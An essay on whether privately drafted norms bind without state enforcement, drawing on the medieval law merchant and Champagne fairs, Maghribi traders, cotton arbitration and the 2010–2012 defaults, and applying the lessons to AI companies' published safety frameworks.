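# Do privately drafted norms bind practitioners without state enforcement? Evidence from merchants, industry codes and certification, and what it implies for AI safety frameworks

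## What it means for a private norm to bind

A private norm is a rule of conduct that comes from the people or firms it governs, or from another private body, rather than from a legislature or regulator. Merchants, professions and trade associations have written such rules for centuries. Grain dealers have their own rules on breach of contract and damages, American hospitals seek accreditation from a private commission, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on how they will test them. Legal scholars put much of this under the loose heading of "private ordering". *Private Ordering and Commercial Arbitration* (Ware, 2019) lists uses of the phrase for contracts, the customs of Californian cattle ranchers, credit rating agencies and the Mafia.

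Scholars disagree about how much these rules change behaviour. Some point to trades whose members settle nearly every dispute among themselves rather than in court. Sceptics reply that people tend to write down what they already do, or that they follow the rules because a court or regulator could enforce them. Both sides can be right about different norms, so each norm has to be examined separately.

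A norm binds when it makes practitioners act differently from how they would have acted without it, including when compliance is costly. A dealer might promise grain at a fixed price. If the market price then falls, delivery is profitable anyway, so it is no evidence of a norm at work. If the market price doubles before the delivery date, the dealer could sell elsewhere for twice as much, so delivery at the old price is some evidence of one. State enforcement means that courts, regulators or police compel compliance or punish a breach, and the question is why the dealer would deliver without it.

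### Adoption, compliance and outcome

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether a norm "worked": whether anyone adopted it, whether the adopters complied, and whether the outcome it was meant to improve, such as the accident rate, got better. A factory may adopt a safety manual that nobody opens. Or its staff may honestly complete every checklist in the manual while accidents continue because the checklists cover the wrong hazards. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organisations, calls the first kind of failure a gap between policy and practice and the second a gap between means and ends. It treats the means-ends gap as more common and more consequential today, when organisations face growing pressure to bring their practice into line with their policy.

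Associations like to report compliance, but it is a poor guide to whether a norm binds. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule causes the desired changes in behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance appeared nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, and the quotas changed almost nothing. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, is similar. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that the treaty measures emissions cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so the collapse had already given Russia huge reductions.

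A rule can also change behavior when people don't comply with it. Most drivers on American freeways exceed the speed limit, yet the limit seems to hold speeds down. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air standards, but the number of days a year on which its ozone exceeded the limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala concedes that other factors may have helped, but the city's failure to comply does not show that the law was ineffective.

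Private norms are especially prone to the whaling problem. A legislature can impose a rule on a minority that dislikes it, but a treaty needs the consent of the states it governs, so, Raustiala argues, governments can pick a standard they will easily meet. Firms that write their own code can do the same. One would therefore expect full compliance if the code were demanding and the firms conscientious, but also if the code required nothing of them.

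### What can enforce a norm without a regulator

Some people follow a norm because they think it is right. When that is not enough, four things can make a breach damaging to whoever commits it, even without a regulator: reputation, repeat dealings, gatekeeping, and contracts that a court would uphold.

A reputation sanction is the loss of future business or standing when others learn of a breach. A debtor who defaults gets a lower credit score. A grain trade association may report in its newsletter that a dealer ignored a ruling by its arbitrators. The sanction hurts only if somebody detects the breach, the news travels, and the people who hear it have other partners to turn to. It also works badly if outsiders cannot tell one firm from another. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when firms fail to regulate themselves,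 the costs often fall on the whole industry rather than on the firm at fault alone. Each firm then has a reason to leave the effort to the others, which economists call free riding.

Repeat play means dealing with the same people or community again and again, so that a breach today forfeits future gains. It can deter a breach even if nobody else learns of it. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, borrow an illustration from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who do not much trust each other would each like to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, provided the other does the same. Neither wants to go first, since the other might then not give. If they split the gift into many small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, and nobody risks more than one instalment. Mnookin and Kornhauser saw the same incentive among divorced couples.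 A father who pays child support monthly can stop if the mother obstructs his visits, and she can obstruct them if he stops paying, although most American courts accepted neither kind of retaliation. Economists have turned this reasoning into a formal model, the repeated game. The incentive weakens when one instalment is left or one party is about to quit the trade, because there is little future gain to lose.

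A gatekeeper controls access to something practitioners need and can refuse it to those who break the norm. A trade association that can expel members has this power if trading outside it is hard, and a medical journal has it over researchers who must publish. Certification schemes are meant to create the same power. A firm submits to a check against a private standard, often a third-party audit by a body that is neither the firm nor its customer, and may display a certificate if it passes. The scheme has force only to the extent that buyers, or others the firm depends on, turn away firms without the certificate.

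A norm in an ordinary contract is only partly private, because private parties write it but the state can enforce it. Ware separates three jobs that governments usually do and private parties can take over: making the rules, judging disputes, and enforcing the judgments. In an ordinary contract, private parties make the rules and public courts do the other two jobs. Arbitration also makes the judging private, since the parties hire their own judge, but a court may still confirm the arbitrator's award and a sheriff may then collect on it. Ware's standard example of all three jobs in private hands is arbitration inside a trade association, where the threat of publicity or expulsion is usually enough and the parties rarely go to court over an award.

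Radin and Wagner go much further in *The Myth of Private Ordering*. They follow the American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s, who held that all law depends on the state because private property and contract presuppose public enforcement. Taken strictly, that view leaves no private norms to study. Even a dealers' club relies on trespass law to keep an expelled member off the premises. But the police would remove the member whichever trade rule had been broken, without knowing whether the club's rules were strict or lax. It seems fair to count a norm as binding without state enforcement if no official compels compliance with that norm or punishes its breach, whatever else the state enforces.

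Even so, many schemes fall in between. They are formally private but operate in what one can call the shadow of the state, meaning that possible lawsuits, regulation or court-enforced awards influence them. The classic account of this influence is Mnookin and Kornhauser's work on divorce. Probably fewer than one in ten American divorces at the time involved a dispute that went before a judge. Court rules shaped the rest anyway, because each spouse had some idea of what a judge would award if talks broke down, and little reason to settle for much less.

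The threat of a law can have the same effect as an existing law. Heritier's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* examined environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once their agreements had headed off the legislation, the threat weakened, and firms carried out their promises under loose control. The two industries then performed differently, which Heritier attributes to the market incentives in each. This sequence is a problem for anyone relying on such promises, because firms write the norm when the pressure is greatest and have to keep it after the pressure has eased. It is one route to erosion, the weakening of a norm over time through breach, rewriting, exit or the loss of the sanction behind it.

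The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives a compatible account, in which successful programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations, and often use third parties to check compliance. But pressure from these organisations mostly threatens members' reputations, so this evidence does not show that the state is indispensable.

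### Telling an effect from a selection effect

Suppose some factories in an industry join a scheme with a safety code, and the others stay out.

| Accidents a year (invented) | Before the scheme | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 8 | down a fifth |
| Non-members | 20 | 16 | down a fifth |

If accidents fall from 10 to 8 among factories that join a safety scheme and from 20 to 16 among those that don't, the scheme appears to have done nothing, because both groups improved by a fifth. Comparing only the later figures would suggest that membership halves accidents, but the members had half as many before the scheme began. Safer factories joined, perhaps because joining required little of them. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before they joined but can be mistaken for an effect of joining. Looking only at members would also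 mislead, by crediting the code with their whole improvement. Whatever reduced accidents among non-members, such as better machinery or a slow year with fewer shifts, probably reduced them among members too.

So a study needs figures from before and after, and a comparison group that did not join. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that members would have improved at the same rate as non-members if there had been no scheme. Nobody can check that directly, but several years of earlier figures help by showing whether the two groups used to move together. The assumption fails if firms tend to join just after hiring a new safety director who would have cut accidents anyway. A comparison can also miss a real effect if non-members copy the code and improve too. The result can also depend on the unit, since the scheme looks harmful when improvement is measured in accidents instead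 of percentages, with non-members improving by four and members by only two.

Selection can also run the other way. Lenox lists adverse selection among the problems of industry self-regulation, meaning that the firms keenest to join may be those with the worst records, because they gain the most from a better reputation. If a scheme attracts mostly bad performers, it will look ineffective in a raw comparison with non-members even if it improves every member.

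Random assignment removes the problem because the groups then differ at the start only by chance. Trade associations do not normally admit members by lot, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which one or two conditions change while most others stay the same. Raustiala's example is Montana, which in the 1990s had no numerical daytime speed limit and required only that people drive reasonably. In the opening months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, and most of those drivers came from out of state. The old limit had greatly restrained a few people but hardly affected most. Robert King and Cass Sunstein, the legal scholars who studied the episode, thought that informal norms governed much of how people drove. Where no natural experiment exists, as is usually the case for medieval fairs, the analyst has only a counterfactual, a best guess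 at what people would have done without the norm.

### AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what protections it will apply when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of these policies include some form of pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model when the required protections are not ready. A framework may also have a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its protections if rivals proceed without comparable ones. A pause commitment binds only if the company keeps it even when pausing would hurt its business most, and so far the companies largely judge for themselves whether they have kept it.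 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories that define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, with no institution able to make them delay or withdraw a model. It is easier to see whether a company has adopted a framework than whether it complies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary report on a model and its tests, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. The paper adds that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with good practices and thin paperwork from one with poor practices and thorough paperwork. Some state enforcement is possible, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.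 In September 2026 six companies also signed a joint pledge at the White House on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads as a decision to stay with self-regulation. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

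## Medieval merchants and the law merchant

The example that advocates of private ordering cite most often is the medieval law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*. As they tell it, the merchants who travelled between the towns and fairs of Europe from about the eleventh century made their own commercial rules, chose judges from their own ranks, and enforced judgments by refusing to deal with anyone who ignored them. If this account is right, for several centuries merchants did all three jobs that Ware separates, before any state could have done them across the same territory.

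### How the story took hold

The modern account of the law merchant dates from the 1980s. Harold Berman, a legal historian, described an integrated body of law that merchants developed among themselves, with judges they elected at each fair or market. Leon Trakman, a legal scholar, gave a similar account, which ends with the new nation states of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries imposing their own statutes. The economist Bruce Benson made the strongest claim, that a "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced body of law" governed almost every aspect of European commerce for several centuries. The legal historian Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, finds the same story repeated in writing on everything from aviation law to cyberspace. Sachs (2002), in *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, recalls encountering it as a congressional intern drafting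 a memorandum on which state's law should apply to website fraud, when commentators wanted a law of cyberspace on the medieval model.

The phrase "law merchant" originally had a much narrower meaning. Kadens reports that its earliest known uses come from late thirteenth-century England, where it referred to procedural privileges in certain courts that heard commercial disputes. Both local people and great international traders who sued there could use these privileges. The idea of one merchant law for all countries became prominent in the seventeenth century, when English lawyers trained in Roman law were losing ground to the common-law courts. The merchant Gerard Malynes argued in a popular 1622 manual that commerce fell under the law of nations, which would have put commercial cases in the Roman lawyers' courts.

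Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, traces the later history of the idea. Historians usually credit its modern form to Levin Goldschmidt, a nineteenth-century German jurist, but his history of commercial law never uses the phrase and relies heavily on Roman law and the law of Italian towns. William Mitchell, a Cambridge undergraduate, was perhaps the first person since Malynes to argue at length that the law merchant had existed, in a prize essay of 1903. He conceded that its rules were vague and differed from place to place. Berman relied on that essay. In 1961 Clive Schmitthoff, a jurist who wanted a tradition of trade law that both sides in the Cold War could accept, made the much bolder claim that the law merchant had been an international custom independent of territorial states. His main source was an eccentric book that a barrister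 had published in 1923. By 1990 the chain of footnotes looked like a century of agreement.

### The model of Milgrom, North and Weingast

The story of the law merchant lacked a good explanation of why a merchant would obey a judge who had no police until Milgrom, North and Weingast offered one in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990).

The model starts with a single deal between two traders, each of whom can be honest or cheat, such as by delivering worse cloth than the sample. If both are honest, each gains 1. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gains α (alpha), which is more than 1, and the victim loses β (beta). The model also assumes that α − β is less than 2, so cheating always reduces the traders' combined gain. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two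 self-interested strangers who meet once will both cheat and gain nothing.

Repeated trade changes this. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader gives to the next deal compared with today's. It is close to 1 for someone who trades often and close to 0 for someone who will probably never come back. If δ is high enough, repeated trade can keep a pair of traders honest. It can also keep traders honest when their partners change, if everyone knows how everyone else behaved last time and a trader who cheats must let the next honest merchant he deals with cheat him once before he returns to good standing. Honesty then survives as long as δ is at least as large as both β/(1+β) and (α−1)/(1+β). If cheating brings in 2 and the victim loses 1, both thresholds are one half.

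That result depends on everyone knowing how other traders have behaved. To show what happens when they don't, Milgrom and colleagues model two endless lines of traders moving in opposite directions. Each trader meets a new partner every period and never learns what that partner did before. Cheating therefore doesn't affect how later partners treat a trader, so it is always the best choice. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which nobody gains by departing alone, everybody cheats every time, however high δ is.

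Then they add a private judge, who keeps a book of unpaid judgments. Each deal now goes through six steps:

1. Each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two traders deal, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid for the query may complain to the judge, at a cost of C.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs f(J), which is at least J and usually more, because value disappears when someone has to sell land or ship coin to raise the money.
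6. The judge records any award that the cheat leaves unpaid, and tells whoever asks next time.

The judge cannot seize anything. The traders do the enforcing by following a simple strategy: query before every deal, deal honestly only if both sides have queried and both records are clean, complain after being cheated, and pay any award. Following it is in every trader's interest exactly when

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α−1, f(C)].

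The left side is the value of staying in the trade. A trader in good standing earns 1−Q on each deal, so his future deals, each discounted by a further factor of δ, are worth (1−Q)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = (1−Q)δ/(1−δ) in total. A trader with an unpaid judgment loses all of that, because nobody will deal honestly with him again. A cheat therefore pays the award only if paying costs him no more than losing that future income.

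The "max" on the right means the larger of the two quantities in brackets. The award has to cost the cheat at least α−1, the extra profit from cheating, or traders would cheat and pay the award. It must also cost the cheat at least f(C), which means that J must cover C, because victims won't complain if complaining would cost them more than they would recover. But the award can't be so large that the cheat would rather disappear than pay it.

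The rule that only traders who have checked a partner's record may complain addresses a free-rider problem. Checking helps deter cheating against everyone, but nobody else would notice if a trader skipped it. The rule gives each trader a selfish reason to pay the fee for checking.

Milgrom and colleagues list three sets of numbers that satisfy the condition, the last of which is the most extreme. Cheating pays seven times as much as honesty (α = 7), the query costs a third of the profit (Q = 0.33), a complaint costs 3, half of anything the cheat hands over is lost on the way, and δ is 0.9. Because half is lost, the payer's cost, f(J), is 2J. The left side is 0.67 × 0.9/0.1, or about 6.03. On the right, α−1 is 6 and f(C) is 2 × 3, also 6. The condition just holds, with an award that costs the cheat 6 and gives the victim 3. The 6 in the judgment column of the paper's table matches f(J). If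 the judge awarded damages of J = 6, paying would cost the cheat 12, more than leaving would.

Changing one number at a time shows how little room there is.

| Change | Value of staying in the trade | Least the award must cost the cheat | Does honesty hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 6 | Just |
| δ falls to 0.85 | 3.80 | 6 | No |
| α rises to 9 | 6.03 | 8 | No |
| C rises to 3.5 | 6.03 | 7 | No |

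The fall in δ weakens the arrangement most, though it only means that traders expect to return slightly less often. All three of the paper's examples are borderline cases like this, so they show the limits of the arrangement. It would hold by a wider margin in a trade with smaller temptations to cheat.

A judge with this much power over reputations might also use it to extort bribes, by threatening to report honest traders as defaulters unless they pay. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can defeat this by refusing and staying away for that round, if they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. But this requires α to be no more than Q + (1−Q)δ/(1−δ), a stricter limit than before. In the last example the limit is about 6.4, below the α of 7, so δ would have to rise to about 0.91. They left open what they thought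 was the hardest problem, in which a trader with an unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it.

### The courts at the fairs

Their historical example is the Champagne fairs, a cycle of six fairs a year in four towns east of Paris. From about 1180 until the 1290s, these were the main meeting point of European trade, where Flemish and French dealers sold cloth to Italians who brought spices and luxuries. Milgrom and colleagues accept that merchants there did not have to query a judge before each deal. They argue that control over entry served the same purpose, because nobody with an unpaid judgment could get in. They also note that the fair would jail a merchant it caught cheating, a power the judge in their model lacks.

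Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reexamined the evidence and found no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of court, from village mayors up to a high tribunal at Troyes, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most of them. Three of the fair towns had their own courts for part of the period, and two religious houses judged disputes on certain days. Merchants chose among these courts. One priory in Provins heard so many cases that it regularly sat until midnight on the last day of its week.

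The fair-warden, who registered contracts and heard creditors' complaints, was the closest equivalent to the judge in the model. But the counts appointed the wardens from the 1170s, and the kings of France appointed them after annexing the county in 1285. By the 1260s wardens could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. Litigants could appeal the wardens' decisions, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 when he took a dismissed claim to the Parlement de Paris, the royal appeal court.

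The counts also protected merchants on the road. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation. Later counts secured safe-conduct treaties with France in 1209, Burgundy in 1220 and Boulogne in 1232. After Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants bound for the fairs in 1242–3, the count, as the prince who controlled access to the fairs, threatened to bar all Piacenzan merchants.

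Edwards and Ogilvie also blame Philip IV of France for the fairs' decline. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. He also repeatedly extracted payments from the Italians, and from 1303 he banned exports of wool and undyed cloth. The tax yield of five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. This is strong evidence that a king could wreck a market, but weaker evidence about whether courts had kept the merchants honest, since even a self-governing trade would leave a place where officials confiscated its goods. The evidence that merchants used the courts, and chose among them, matters more for that question.

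Debtors who had already gone home were harder to reach. After about 1260 the wardens could write to the authorities where the debtor was and, after at least three letters, threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. London put the wardens off for seven years, and Florence once replied that it was too busy. Edwards and Ogilvie find no sign that anyone used these bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, by which time the fairs had thrived for eighty years. They suggest that absent debtors paid because they could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, which would have cost most merchants more than the debt. This loss corresponds to the left side of the 1990 inequality, with a count's court in place of the private judge.

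The economist Avner Greif offers another explanation, that towns held each other's merchants collectively liable. If a merchant defaulted, the creditor's home court would seize property from the defaulter's fellow townsmen, so each town had a reason to make its own merchants pay. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that most merchants at the fairs, including the Flemish, never had a community court there, and that the fair wardens aimed their bans at whichever authority had refused to enforce the debt. In 1299–1300, for example, the wardens pursued a Florentine in London and threatened the merchants of London, not those of Florence.

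Evidence from the Easter fair at St Ives in Huntingdonshire points the same way. Fourteen of its annual court rolls survive from between 1270 and 1324. From these, Sachs found that the court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey under a grant Henry I made in 1110. The abbot or his representatives appointed the court's officers, and his men collected fines, seized the goods of absent defendants and took others to jail. Merchants helped to reach judgments, but unfree tenants did the same in ordinary manor courts. The court did not always judge well. In 1293 a debtor won with what was almost certainly a forged receipt because the court would not let the other side challenge a written deed.

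Merchants also did not share one set of rules. In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), Kadens argued that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, and that customs seldom stayed the same as they spread from place to place. Her later article gives the example of freight charges after a shipwreck. One rule in Lübeck gave the shipowner half the freight on salvaged goods, and another gave all of it. The statutes of the Hanseatic League, the association of northern trading towns, based the charge on how far the ship had travelled. Foreign merchants asked brokers and innkeepers, who knew the local customs and whom to trust.

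Kadens also describes a merchant whose case is a problem for the model. The Hanseatic League expelled Tideman Bloumeroot in the mid-fourteenth century and forbade its members to form partnerships with him. He became a citizen of Bruges, set up as a moneychanger, and died ten years later among the richest men in town. The model assumes that an outcast never earns anything again. If he can earn a good living elsewhere, expulsion takes away only the difference between the two incomes, so the largest award a cheat would willingly pay is smaller. Milgrom and colleagues had admitted that they could not explain how news of a breach travelled from one trading centre to another.

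### What the defenders reply

Milgrom and colleagues called their model a stylisation that did not represent any particular place or date. They allowed that a judge might be a local official, and suggested that at Champagne the lord could appoint the judges and tax the deals they registered. The model still holds if a count appoints the judge, as long as the count's men do not seize property or jail anyone, but at Champagne they did both.

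Others have fallen back on what Dyble calls the "soft" version, in which merchant law was largely customary and roughly the same everywhere. Evidence from a single archive can't refute this version, because any difference found there counts as minor. Dyble objects that its defenders take a few legal techniques that spread slowly over centuries and treat them as a system that existed at one particular time. This version is also not useful as a model for modern trade, where differences of the same size cause serious trouble.

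A better reply is that some merchant courts did exist. In the thirteenth century, the guilds of the Flemish towns told their members to take internal disputes to an elected guild officer instead of the English fair courts. Kadens herself reports this, as evidence of how parochial merchants were. This was private judging, but it covered people from one town, who would see each other again at home. In disputes with outsiders, the guild could only press for a settlement. Private judging worked where merchants already dealt with each other repeatedly, which makes norms easier to enforce without a state.

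Whether to call a count who ran fairs for profit a state seems mostly a matter of wording, since the merchants did not control his courts and his officers could imprison them. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, argues that merchant custom might not have succeeded in regulating commerce without public police power behind it. Merchants also had to bargain with the fairs' rulers for guarantees against extortion, according to Sgard (2015) in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*. In work on pre-modern credit, summarised in barnoldlaw's *Credit Referencing* (2015), Kadens gives governments little or no part in inventing forms of lending, but questions whether the wish for a good name was enough to keep borrowers honest.

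In *How Important Is State Enforcement for Trade?* (2008), the economist Peter Leeson defends private enforcement with modern rather than medieval evidence. He estimated how much trade grew between countries that joined the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Trade grew only modestly, and Leeson inferred that most of it had not depended on such enforcement. This supports the general case for private ordering but is not evidence about medieval merchants. It is also weaker than it looks, because traders outside the Convention could still use ordinary national courts.

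### The Maghribi traders

Another medieval case is still in dispute. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants, many with roots in what is now Tunisia, who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo kept discarded papers in a storeroom, the Geniza. A merchant in Egypt might ship goods to an agent in Sicily, who sold them and sent back the proceeds. The agent could easily lie about the price or keep the money.

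In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued that the traders acted as a coalition. They hired each other as agents, and if an agent cheated one of them, none would employ him until he had made amends. They also paid agents enough that losing the work would cost more than theft would bring in. In later versions of the model, even merchants whom the agent had never harmed gain by joining the boycott, because an agent whom others shun has little future work to lose and so needs higher pay to stay honest. Greif's best-known example is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom traders accused of embezzlement around 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the man he had wronged.

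Edwards and Ogilvie also disputed this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders did business with outsiders and took agency disputes to court. Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, that they had misread the documents and exaggerated the role of the courts.

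We cannot determine whether group boycotts deterred cheating by counting the known cases of punishment. In the 1990 model, when the threat works nobody cheats, so nobody complains and the judge awards nothing. A boycott that deterred cheating would leave few traces, but so would a court that deterred it, or traders hiring relatives and friends who would have been honest anyway. The letters show that these merchants worried a great deal about their reputations. It remains unclear whether they punished as a group and how much they relied on the possibility of a lawsuit.

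The historical findings do not affect the model's mathematics. If its condition holds, a judge with a record book and no police can keep strangers honest. The Champagne fairs were offered as evidence that real merchants had met the condition without a state, but the records show merchants who could choose among public courts. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* still explains the model through a cheat who flees town, while noting that some research doubts the law merchant existed as a legal code. That seems a fair way to use the model. Better-documented cases, such as the private courts of cotton and diamond dealers, are better for testing whether any real trade meets the condition.

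## Cotton and diamond traders' private courts

American cotton merchants have run their own tribunals since the mid-1800s, and many of the case files survive. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) uses those files, the trade's rulebooks, and interviews with merchants and mills to describe how the tribunals worked. Bernstein's earlier study describes the private courts of New York diamond dealers, who had even greater opportunities to cheat. Both trades later came under severe strain, so they also show when such arrangements fail.

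### How the cotton tribunals worked

Merchants buy cotton from farmers and sell it to spinning mills. The merchants' association and the mills' association jointly wrote the Southern Mill Rules, which in 1984 covered 75 to 80 per cent of the cotton that American mills bought. Members of both associations had to ratify any change, which made revision slow but kept either side from writing the rules to suit itself. Merchants trading with each other used the rules of a regional association or of the Memphis Cotton Exchange. About half of international contracts followed the rules of the Liverpool Cotton Association, which later became the International Cotton Association.

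Under American commercial law, judges must read a contract in light of good faith, reasonableness and the customs of the trade. The Southern Mill Rules use the word "reasonable" once, and instead set fixed deadlines, such as ten business days to complain about quality, and a fixed formula for damages. A seller who fails to deliver owes the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound. If the contract was for 500,000 pounds at 60 cents a pound and the market price is 70 cents, the seller owes $52,500. The buyer gets nothing for an idle mill or a lost customer. In a 1996 case, a buyer claimed $158,500 for such losses, and the arbitrators awarded none of it.

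The arbitrators came from the trade, but they rarely let its customs override the written rules. One retired arbitrator told Bernstein that custom and the background of a deal were "infinitely variable", so arbitrators looked only at the contract and then at the rules. Admirers of the law merchant describe nearly the opposite, a body of custom that every trader knew.

A dispute between a merchant and a mill went to a Board of Appeals, which, despite its name, heard the case first. Each association chose one arbitrator. They held no hearing and worked from briefs and documents that omitted the parties' names. Evidence closed within thirty days of filing. Between 1975 and 1996 the Board heard 28 cases and never needed a third arbitrator to settle a disagreement.

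The associations sent the Board's opinions to all their members, still without the parties' names, although in important cases members soon learned the names through gossip. Bernstein thinks this partial secrecy benefited insiders. An opinion might reveal that a firm was close to bankruptcy, and merchants who knew which firm it was could protect themselves before the railways and insurers that dealt with it found out.

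A merchant who ignored an award risked expulsion from a shippers' association, which would publicise the expulsion widely. Other traders were reluctant to deal with expelled merchants, and only members could take part in the international trade. The mills' association did not expel its members, perhaps because a mill could do well without belonging to it. But there were few mills, so merchants and banks soon heard when one had not paid. That mill then had to buy cotton at a higher price, pay cash before delivery, or go without.

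According to Bernstein, merchants obeyed awards promptly unless they were bankrupt or close to it. Winners could ask a court in Memphis to enforce an award but rarely had to. Neither prompt payment nor the low number of cases is enough to show that the norm was binding.

Bernstein found that in 54 per cent of the arbitration cases, the two sides clearly did not expect to deal with each other again, usually because one was insolvent, closing an office or under new ownership, or because the person behind the deal had retired. Another 18 per cent arose from a government subsidy that made large sums depend on who held the cotton on a particular day. So traders mostly went to arbitration when they had no future dealings to protect or when the stakes had suddenly jumped.

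While merchants expected to keep trading with each other, they accepted late deliveries and extended payment dates. Strict arbitrators made this forgiveness safer, because a merchant who had twice accepted late payment could still insist on the contract the third time. Under the ordinary commercial code, a court might have held that the terms had changed.

The best evidence that the norms bound merchants comes from bankruptcies. An insolvent merchant lost membership and needed the other members' votes to get it back. They were unlikely to agree unless the merchant repaid all debts within the trade, including any that a bankruptcy court had cancelled and no court could enforce. Association officials described merchants who were turned down, repaid everything and were then readmitted. These accounts come from people who ran the system, though, and would not include merchants who left the trade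 instead.

### The price spike of 2010–2012

International cotton traders relied on a similar arrangement, though they were further apart and often strangers. Townsend (2015), who used to run the International Cotton Advisory Committee, explains that the International Cotton Association's rules recognise no excuse for breaking a contract, not even events outside a trader's control. A trader must perform the contract or settle the difference in price, which the trade calls invoicing back. If the trader does neither, the other side can go to arbitration. The Association publishes a list of firms that leave awards unpaid, commonly called the blacklist, and forbids its members to trade with them. For decades a listing brought shame and usually accompanied bankruptcy.

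Cotton rose to a record of about $2.20 a pound in March 2011 and then fell below $1, according to Fox Business' *Insight*. As the price climbed, many farmers who had agreed in 2010 to sell their crop at much lower prices reneged. Merchants, who buy from farmers and sell to mills, then had to pay far more to meet their export commitments. Mills signed contracts at record prices, often for delivery a year later, and many backed out when the price collapsed, so the merchants lost money again.

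In September 2012 the National Cotton Council (2012), which represents the American industry, told officials in Washington that contracts worth nearly $1 billion, for more than four million bales, were in default or at risk of it. That was about 7 per cent of a $14 billion market. Many of the other contracts were presumably close to the market price and cost little to keep, so the remaining 93 per cent doesn't show that the norm held. But many mills kept expensive contracts at enormous losses, and others negotiated new terms, so the norm still bound part of the trade.

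A simple calculation with invented figures shows why others defaulted. Suppose a mill agreed to buy two million pounds of cotton at $2.00 a pound, and its good standing in the trade is worth $1 million in future business.

| Market price at delivery | Cost of keeping the contract or paying the award | Value of good standing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $200,000 | $1 million | Pay |
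| $1.60 | $800,000 | $1 million | Pay |
| $0.90 | $2.2 million | $1 million | Default |

The award grows as the price falls, but the harm from being blacklisted does not. In the terms of the 1990 model, the gain from cheating jumped until paying the award cost more than staying in the trade was worth. The unchanged sanction, which had been strong enough for ordinary price movements, became too weak.

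Good standing probably became less valuable at the same time to mills close to failure. The president of the Bangladesh Cotton Association said mills there had lost their credit lines as the cotton price more than halved.

Townsend reports 242 arbitrations at the Association in 2011 and 247 in 2012, then 76 in 2013 and 45 in 2014. Between 2011 and early 2013, the blacklist grew by more than a third, to over 500 firms. By Townsend's own count, it reached 723 firms on 8 May 2015, including 101 in Bangladesh, 95 in India and 93 in China.

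Townsend concluded that losers were ignoring nearly every award. That seems too strong, because he compared two and a half years of new listings with only the arbitrations of 2013 and 2014, although many of those listings must have come from the much larger number of disputes in the previous two years. According to the Association's records, about 185 companies disregarded rulings in the two years to early 2013, and Townsend counted 182 new listings after that. The total is roughly 370 firms, compared with 610 arbitrations from 2011 to 2014. These figures suggest that ignoring an award had become common but not universal, though they don't give a default rate, because some firms may have lost several cases and some cases may have ended without an award.

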